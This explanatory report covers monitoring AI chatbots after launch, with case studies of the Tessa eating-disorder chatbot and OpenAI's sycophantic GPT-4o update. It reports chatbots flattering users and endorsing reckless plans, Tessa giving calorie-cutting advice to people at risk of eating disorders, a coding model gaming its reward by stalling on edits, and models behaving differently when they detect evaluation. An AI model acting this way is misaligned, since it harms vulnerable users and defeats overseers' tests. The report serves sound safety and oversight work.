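# Monitoring AI systems after launch: how safety changes with model updates, prompt changes and user behaviour

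## What is monitored after launch and what can change

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system while people are using it. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer tests it with questions and grades the replies. After release, the questions come from the public, and some involve problems the chatbot wasn't designed for. The developer also trains new versions and edits the instructions that steer the chatbot. Any of these changes can make a system that passed its safety tests less safe. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the chatbot had become excessively flattering.

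Monitoring teams look for safety signals, which are signs that a system may be causing harm or that a user may be at risk. Examples include unsafe medical advice and messages that hint at suicide. Teams also look for drift, which is a change over time, intended or not, in how a system behaves or what people use it for.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). It counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", which includes a system in a trial with a few hundred patients. It counts any type of measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, but leaves out studies of society at large, such as counts of how many firms have adopted AI.

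### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The developer makes the model, and the deployer offers a service built on it. The deployer may be a different organisation, such as a clinic that uses the model through an API, an interface for other software. Before the user's first message, the model receives a system prompt containing the deployer's standing instructions. Many services also give the model notes from the user's earlier conversations ("memory") and documents that a search program retrieves for the user's question. Filters check incoming messages and outgoing replies.

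The reply depends on all of these at once, so a change in any one can alter safety even if the product's name stays the same. The following examples are invented but ordinary. A model with new weights gives a different answer to the same question about fasting. An engineer shortens the system prompt and deletes the line about crisis services. Memory of a user's old complaints about her sister biases every later reply against the sister. The document store still holds a leaflet with last year's dosage, and the model quotes it accurately. Somebody loosens a filter that used to block too much. The users change from office workers to lonely teenagers while the system stays the same.

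### Changes to the model, the software and the users

Developers often replace a model without changing the API address that customers use. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for managing such updates, describes providers that alter weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure in this way. A deployer may be able to choose between a model alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer version, and a pinned version, which is meant to stay fixed. If the clinic in the example uses an alias, its model can change without the clinic doing anything. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) warns that further training can erode a model's safe behaviour even when the new data are harmless, because the training disturbs parameters on which that behaviour depends.

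The prompt and the surrounding software can do similar damage with the weights untouched. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is an unusually detailed account of this. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Claude Code is its programming assistant. Users had complained for weeks that it was getting worse, and the company traced the complaints to three separate changes:

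- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long reasoning made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it began to discard old reasoning when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a system prompt line that capped most final replies at 100 words. The line went out on April 20, after it had hurt the quality of the code.

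Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected because the changes applied only to the products built on top. Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems at first. The word limit had passed several weeks of testing, and one test showed a 3% drop only after engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing prompt lines one at a time. The changes reduced Claude Code's quality, not its safety, but a length limit in a health chatbot could just as easily cut off the warning at the end of an answer.

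Anthropic had released the word limit on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, rates changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. Otherwise, a tester who finds a worse answer can't tell which change to undo.

Users are the third source of change, and the one engineers control least. A participant in a NIST workshop pointed out that it "changes the stakes" whether a system is used by children, people in elder care or doctors. Another asked how to document how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot for recipes may months later ask it whether to leave her husband. Engineers who reran the old tests would not detect this change, because the model would still answer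 the old questions the same way.

### Models that keep learning

Most deployed models do not learn from their conversations. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it, and the evaluation stays valid until the next update. Memory and retrieved documents fit this sequence because they change only the text the model receives, not its weights. If a retrieved document turns out to be harmful, the deployer can delete it.

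Continual learning means that a model's weights change during use. The Oxford essay illustrates the danger with an imaginary programming assistant. Users sometimes push back when it refuses a request, and many of them have good reasons. If training rewards whatever satisfies users, the assistant gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the safety report no longer describes the model in use, and engineers have no reliable way to remove one bad pattern from the weights. According to the essay, which dates from January 2026, continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models.

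Two months later, the company behind the code editor Cursor described something close to it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The team collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs regression tests and releases the result. A new version can appear every five hours. Each version is fixed while it serves users, so the model does not learn in mid-conversation, but five hours leaves outside experts little time to test anything. The method also taught Composer to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The team noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

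### What happens to one message

Suppose a user tells a wellbeing chatbot that she has stopped eating and sees no point in going on, and the service logs only her message and the reply. An investigator can read what the chatbot told her but can't work out which part of the system was responsible. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends also logging the model version, the retrieved documents and the outputs of safety detectors.

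A classifier, a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as "possible suicide risk" and "no concern", then scores the message. The classifier may itself be a language model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation, each for a specific type of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the message for attention. Some flags trigger an automatic response, and others go into a queue for human reviewers, who, according to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, decide borderline cases and check the automated systems.

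The right action depends on the reason for the flag. For a user in distress, the service can give a more careful reply or show a hotline number, and some services can alert another person. For a user who seems to be planning harm, Anthropic's options include adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation, stopping the reply, warning the user and closing the account. If the reviewer concludes that the user did nothing unusual and the chatbot's answer was the problem, the system needs a new prompt, a stricter filter, a corrected memory entry or a rollback to the previous version. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a training page for engineers, adds a last step in which the team that owned the incident turns it into a permanent test.

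Setting the classifier's threshold means balancing missed cases against false flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. A lower threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so the service misses fewer people at risk, but reviewers read more messages from people who are not at risk, such as those quoting a song. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all messages or users that truly have the property being detected. When the base rate is very low, most flags can be false even if the classifier seldom errs. Precision is easier to check than recall because reviewers can read what the classifier flagged. Estimating recall requires someone to read a sample of the conversations it did not flag, nearly all of which are private and harmless.

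### Flags, rates and fixed tests

A flag concerns one conversation and is useful only if it comes in time. Developers also track rates across all conversations, such as the share each week that mention self-harm. For this purpose, Anthropic groups conversations by topic and summarizes individual interactions in ways that can reveal patterns no single message would show. Rates are hard to interpret because the share of worrying conversations may rise when the model gets worse, when different people use it, or when someone retrains the classifier.

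A fixed test takes the users out of the comparison. Engineers keep a regression set, a collection of test inputs, and rerun it after every change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple statistic for comparing one version with the next, the probability *D* that a request gets a different type of outcome. Engineers estimate it from the regression set:

$$D \approx \frac{\text{test requests whose outcome type changed}}{\text{all test requests}}$$

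The possible response types include an answer, a refusal, a referral to a human and an authorised action. If an update turns 15 refusals into answers and 15 answers into refusals across 1,000 test requests, the overall refusal rate stays the same. But *D* is 0.03 because 30 responses changed type, and the engineers know which 30 requests to read. *D* misses changes in content when the response type stays the same, a large limitation that *RADE* acknowledges. If both versions answer a question about dieting and only the second answer is dangerous, *D* records no change, so someone still has to grade the content.

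Ordinary software monitoring can miss changes in an AI system's behaviour. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant that stops listing non-stop flights first after an unannounced model update. The program returns no error and runs no slower, and weeks pass before anyone identifies the pattern.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, compares fixed tests, live monitoring and user complaints. Fixed tests are quick and reproducible, but give false confidence when they don't resemble real use. Live monitoring shows what people actually do, but it detects problems only after they have reached users, and there is usually no correct answer to grade against. Complaints reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but few users complain, and those who do rarely explain what went wrong.

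### Why tests before launch are not enough

Even thorough testing before launch can miss faults, so monitoring has to continue afterwards, although testing once would be cheaper. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that replies safely 99 times in 100 will probably pass a test that asks the question once, but if 100,000 users then ask it, about 1,000 of them will get an unsafe reply. Testers can repeat each question many times, but they can't predict everything the public will ask, or how a conversation will go after the fortieth message. Some faults also take time to appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions reliance on outdated information as a problem that may appear only in real use.

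Rao and colleagues cite research in which models could detect that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently under test. Even a perfect test would cover only the version, prompt and users included in it. Early testing is still necessary, because monitoring finds a fault only after somebody has encountered it.

### What NIST found missing

For AI 800-4, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The document gives total attendance as over 250, although its figures for the separate workshops (33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium) add up to 216. Rao and colleagues sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

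| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides consistent service |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including transparency and the quality of outputs |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
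| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including effects on human flourishing |

Chatbots that give personal advice fall largely under the human factors category. This category made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it.

Participants wanted baselines for detecting drift and thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review. They also lacked reliable correct answers for grading a live system, because expert labels arrive late, are expensive or do not exist. Logs are kept in separate places. One company may run the model, another the app and a third the document search, so nobody can easily reconstruct what happened to a single message. Some participants did not know what their organisation was supposed to do once it detected an anomaly.

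These findings list what practitioners find difficult. They come from notes, not recordings, and can't show how often monitoring fails. Figures on monitoring practice are scarce. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which argues that developers can't be left to evaluate themselves, cites an estimate that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that only 9% of small firms do.

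Information sharing may be the hardest gap to close, because no single organisation can do it alone. A developer does not know how people use its model inside another company's service unless that company, the deployer, monitors the use and reports back. The deployer may not know what its supplier has changed. Logs may contain personal data that the deployer cannot lawfully pass on without consent, and firms have little incentive to publicise their own incidents.

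## The Tessa chatbot: when a supplier changes the system

In May 2023 Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, gave people tips on losing weight. The company that ran Tessa had added a feature that composed new replies. But the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the charity that offered the chatbot on its website, believed Tessa could only give replies that specialists had written in advance.

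### The scripted version

A team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, developed the Tessa chatbot. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, NEDA began funding the team in 2018 to find ways to use technology to reach the roughly 80% of people with eating disorders who get no formal help. Tessa ran on software from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

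Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe Tessa's design in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. Tessa led women aged 18 to 30 through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as body image and exercise. The researchers wrote the replies, and rules decided which one a user received. X2AI's platform also contained some artificial intelligence, which judged whether a message was positive or negative, and a crisis module that reacted to certain phrases. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. Still, this software chose between prepared replies rather than writing its own.

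This version did fairly well in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). The researchers assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either to the chatbot or to a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by about a fifth of a standard deviation more in the chatbot group, a small effect. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high there. Depression and anxiety changed no more than in the control group.

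The team also monitored what Tessa told people. Between December 2019 and May 2020, seven reviewers read the transcripts every month, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. They found some alarming exchanges. In one, Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, the user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. The team replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question, though the new reply still did not address her answer. Changes also caused new faults, such as when an added reminder message left some users unable to unsubscribe.

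The whole review took the team at most 60 hours over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings. From March 10, 2020, the reviewers found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments. Chan and colleagues still recommended that reviewers keep reading transcripts after a program is "finalized", because any later change might introduce problems.

### What Cass changed

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not already have one. Cass operated it for free. Later that year, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, confirmed this in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), he described the change as part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer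 feature".

The scripted Tessa answered questions poorly. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told Yahoo Life that it would respond to anything unfamiliar with a line such as "I don't understand you" (*An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice*, 2023). This was frustrating for users, but it also meant that Tessa could not answer a question about cutting calories until the new feature was added.

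The trial had not tested this version. Sharp and colleagues make the general point that results for a rule-based chatbot may not hold for one that generates text, and that results for an AI chatbot may not hold after an upgrade. The people responsible for Tessa went on describing the old version. In the spring of 2023 Fitzsimmons-Craft, who was no longer involved in developing Tessa, assured WHYY that it couldn't "go off the rails". Sarah Chase, a NEDA vice president, gave Gizmodo a similar assurance, reported in *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*.

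### The advice and the withdrawal

In March 2023, days after the staff of its telephone and text helpline formed a union, NEDA told them it would close the service. An email to volunteers presented Tessa as part of what would follow the helpline, although Thompson later denied that the chatbot was a replacement. A national radio report on May 24 drew attention to the plan, and people went to the website to try the chatbot.

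One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorder field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and it mentioned "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She posted about the exchange on Instagram on May 29.

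Others got similar advice. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised against losing weight. When she asked how many calories to cut, Tessa still recommended a daily cut of 500 to 1,000, according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023). It also suggested that she see a dietitian or healthcare provider. Doctors interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) said that losing one to two pounds a week is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but wrong for somebody with anorexia. The reply might therefore have passed a general test of medical accuracy, but it was dangerous because of who was likely to read it.

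Chase first called Maxwell's post "a flat out lie" in a comment, then asked for screenshots and deleted her comments. On May 30, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down. Maxwell told Peoria Public Radio (2023) that the takedown took only hours. NEDA responded quickly to the complaint, but by then the generative feature had been running for at least five months.

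### Who knew what

NEDA's explanation changed. It told Cheddar News that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that someone had hacked the chatbot. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson reported a 600% rise in traffic and blamed "bad actors" who had tried to trick Tessa. After reading Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft told KSHB, in *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, that she suspected either a bug or a newly activated feature that worked like ChatGPT. Rauws at first did not say whether Tessa had generative features. He later confirmed that it did, so hacking was no longer needed to explain Tessa's answers to Maxwell and Conason, who had asked ordinary questions.

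The two organisations still disagree about whether Cass had permission to upgrade Tessa. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, while Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused. The press accounts don't quote the contract, so both statements could be true. A contract can allow a supplier to improve its software without requiring it to announce each improvement.

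They also disagree about earlier warnings. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity. Tessa had told her to choose healthy snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws says it came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen the new feature fail months before Maxwell did, and both organisations treated it as one bad answer without asking why a scripted chatbot had produced it.

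Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over the holiday weekend, or 0.1%. The share of conversations affected may have been higher. If a typical conversation had 50 messages (an invented number), as many as 25 of the 500 conversations, or 5%, could have contained harmful advice. The count is also a poor guide to ordinary weeks, because many of the weekend's visitors were testing the chatbot. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaint, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots.

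Rauws also pointed out that Cass restricted the feature to authoritative sources, attached disclaimers to generated answers and usually fixed reported flaws within an hour. These safeguards all depended on someone recognising and reporting a bad answer. Sharp and colleagues object that members of the public had to raise the alarm on social media. A few hours a month of reading transcripts, as the designers had done in 2020, would have given NEDA a reasonable chance of finding the new replies itself.

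### Pinning a version

A deployer today can often prevent this kind of surprise by pinning the model version, but only if it has direct access to the model. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest", by contrast, points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to the alias on November 24, 2026, warns that the underlying model will keep changing, and recommends other models for production services.

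Pinned versions eventually expire. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a notice that several pinned GPT-5 versions will shut down on December 10, 2026, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini that the customer's service runs on. Notice periods can be generous. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that users of some image models got six months. Pinning thus gives the deployer time to test a replacement before it has to switch.

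NEDA couldn't have kept Tessa on a fixed version, because Cass controlled the whole service. A charity in that position would need a contract that requires notice of every change, access to a test copy and the right to refuse changes. Even without one, its staff could have typed the same 50 questions into the public chat window every week and compared the answers.

### Testing an update before accepting it

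This list of questions is a small regression set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set that combines tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias with examples of past failures. The tests run automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or the main document collection changes. Because the wording of the answers may vary, the tests check for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal. The deployer then accepts the change or rolls it back. Under this scheme, Ostroff's exchange about snacks would have become a permanent test in October 2022.

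*Test Before You Deploy* turns the idea into a procedure with three parts. Production contracts are rules that set measurable limits on the model's behaviour. A regression suite groups the test prompts by type of risk and runs each one several times. Compatibility gates compare each group's results with the contracts and block the update for review if any group falls short. Because each group has to pass separately, a large improvement in one can't hide a failure in another.

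The proposal's own example is a programming assistant. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, all its structured output must have the correct format, and its code must contain no security violations. For a chatbot like Tessa, the contracts might look like this:

| Risk group | Example of a test message | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for diet advice | "How many calories should I cut?" | No calorie or weight target in any run |
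| Signs of restricted eating | "My goal this week is not to eat" | No praise, and an offer of help, in every run |
| Course content | "Start conversation 2" | Correct conversation in at least 95% of runs |

If an update fails, the deployer can adapt the prompt, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

Nobody has yet shown that this works in a live service. The paper describes a manual trial of parts of it, using 25 programming prompts, seven Claude models and three to five runs per prompt. Functions for databases and authentication stayed stable from model to model, while structured output changed more, which supports the case for separate groups. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test the next. The suspected cause was an unannounced change by the provider, but the evidence is weak because identical prompts also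 passed on some runs and failed on others. The pass marks were chosen by intuition, and the trial included no health advice and no working gate. The paper calls the trial exploratory and leaves open how many runs are enough and how strict a threshold should be.

A test gate can block an update only if the deployer decides when to switch versions, for example by pinning the current one. If the provider changes the model under the same name, as outside researchers concluded had happened with ChatGPT in 2023, users already have the new version when the tests run. The tests can then only detect problems, and the deployer needs another model or a scripted version to fall back on. Some researchers avoid the problem by using a rule-based chatbot, such as the newer eating disorder chatbot tested in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*.

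### Counting changed outcomes

The drift statistic *D* from *RADE* gives a deployer one number with which to begin a comparison. Written out in full, it is

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request drawn from 𝒟, the requests the service receives, and *g* gives the type of outcome for that request (for example, answer, abstain or escalate) under version *t* or the next version.

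Suppose a deployer runs 500 test requests through both versions and 12 outcomes change type. The estimated rate of change is 12/500, or 2.4%. With this sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 4%. The rate doesn't measure whether the update is better or worse, so someone has to read the 12 cases. If the old version abstained when people asked for calorie targets and the new one answers, a single case may be reason enough to stop the update.

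Even if none of the 500 outcomes changes, the true rate of change may be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no change in 500 independent requests is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. With 95% confidence, the deployer can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.6%, or 60 changed outcomes per 10,000 requests. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no changes. If an update caused one bad reply per 1,000 requests, roughly the share that Cass reported for messages, a random set of 500 would miss the problem about 60% of the time.

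These calculations assume that the test requests are a random sample of real ones. Most regression sets are not, because engineers fill them with risky cases. A set full of questions about dieting would be much more likely to expose Tessa's new feature, but its *D* would not estimate the rate among ordinary users. *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, recommends running a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one. Because a model's answers vary by chance, engineers should first run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 10 of 500 requests, 12 changes after an update are very little evidence that the update had an effect.

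*D* would probably have detected Tessa's upgrade, because the scripted version abstained on unfamiliar questions and the generative one answered them. But *D* does not detect when answers get worse within the same outcome type, and the type can be hard to assign. The advice to Conason combined a calorie target with a suggestion to see a professional. If an earlier version had only referred her to a dietitian, a program that sorted both answers under "escalate" would have recorded no change. Whoever grades answers from a chatbot like Tessa therefore needs to know how a calorie target can affect a person with an eating disorder.

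## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike NEDA, OpenAI controlled all of its chatbot's software. It ran several kinds of tests on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, but the update still made the chatbot less safe. The model became much more sycophantic, meaning that it more often agreed with users, flattered them or validated their feelings at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and accepts that such replies raise mental health concerns.

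OpenAI published that post on May 2, after a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom contradict OpenAI on an important point.

### How OpenAI made the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To make an update, engineers start with a base model trained to predict text. They use supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

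The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Their relative weights shape the result. In the simplest case, the total reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted sum of the separate scores:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x,y)$$

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

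An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether he should quit his job to sell candles. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.5, but users rate the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. One proposed change gives user ratings 30% of the total weight. Another adjusts the primary signal and happens to raise the flattering reply's score on it to 0.6.

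| Version | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With user ratings only | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| With the adjusted primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead. With both, training begins to favour flattery.

The evidence for this explanation is moderate. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and reported no experiment like Anthropic's, which removed lines of Claude Code's system prompt one at a time. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

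It is also unclear how new the ratings signal was. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on the ratings before, despite collecting them for years (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's). But OpenAI had described such ratings in its first account as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so the update may have introduced a new use of them.

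### What each check measured

OpenAI tested the new model offline on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the launch process. This gap is hard to excuse, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

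OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, along with questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Neither category includes a user who describes a reckless plan and hopes for encouragement. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, for its most advanced models and risky new products.

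In the spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talked with the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion in the channel never became a formal finding, in which case the testers would have identified the fault but the launch process had no place to record it.

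The last check was an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and how people used the model. HH did very well on these measures. Users preferred its replies, and four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

This result added little to what OpenAI already knew, because training had rewarded the model for replies that earn a thumbs-up and the A/B test then counted thumbs-ups. If flattery earns approval, a model that has learned to flatter will pass such a test easily. An independent check would have needed a measure that training had not already raised, such as experts' grades on a random sample of replies.

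OpenAI therefore had to choose between positive test results and the doubts of a few expert testers. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Only the expert testers were in a position to notice sycophancy, even though several kinds of positive evidence had seemed to agree.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. For the next two days it monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

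The prompt change was a stopgap. Engineers can edit a system prompt in minutes, but such edits affect replies less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with that model.

OpenAI rolled back to GG, its update from late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI kept GG and adjusted the system prompt. Any organisation that relies on rollback as a safety measure should test the older version for the same fault before it needs to roll back.

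### Why user approval is a poor safety signal

The update's flattery was absurd enough for users to notice at once. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post by a user who had proposed selling "shit on a stick" and was advised to invest $30,000. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) covered more serious reports, in which users described replies that supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI has not explained how much it learned from its internal signals beyond what these complaints showed.

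The people who complained had recognised the flattery, so they were probably not the ones most at risk from it. Somebody who believes he has made a great discovery sees nothing to report when ChatGPT agrees, and may well give the reply a thumbs-up.

Another weakness is that users rate a reply within seconds of reading it but may not learn for weeks whether the advice was good. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term measures can also mislead. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful, but people who have become dependent on a chatbot also return every day.

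Rare harm is also hard to detect in averages. Suppose an update pleases nearly everyone but seriously harms one user in 100,000 (an invented rate). An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about one such person, and even if all their ratings were negative, the average would not visibly change.

Negative reactions are more useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers) to search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse, and then to assess whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. OpenAI uses mood only to decide where to look and does not train the model to improve it, which avoids the mistake of April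 2025. But the search would probably miss users whom flattery had made happy, because it looks only for moods that get worse.

### How much harm a few days can do

OpenAI limited the damage by acting quickly. It noticed the fault within two days of completing the rollout and removed the update two days later. By comparison, Tessa's generative feature ran for at least five months, and Anthropic took weeks to explain the decline in Claude Code.

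About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Not all of them used it during the four days the update was live, and most who did were presumably asking about things like recipes or spreadsheets. If the update led one in 100,000 of those 500 million to make a serious mistake, that would be 5,000 people. The rollback could not undo any decisions users had already made, such as resigning from a job because ChatGPT had praised their business plan.

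Nobody knows how many people HH harmed. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases extend well beyond the four days, so they can't be used to measure the harm from HH.

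OpenAI quickly detected the sudden, extreme sycophancy of the April update, but took months to deal with the milder sycophancy that had developed gradually before it. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The rollback restored the earlier version, GG, which was still mildly sycophantic, and OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o as the default model until August.

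### What OpenAI changed afterwards

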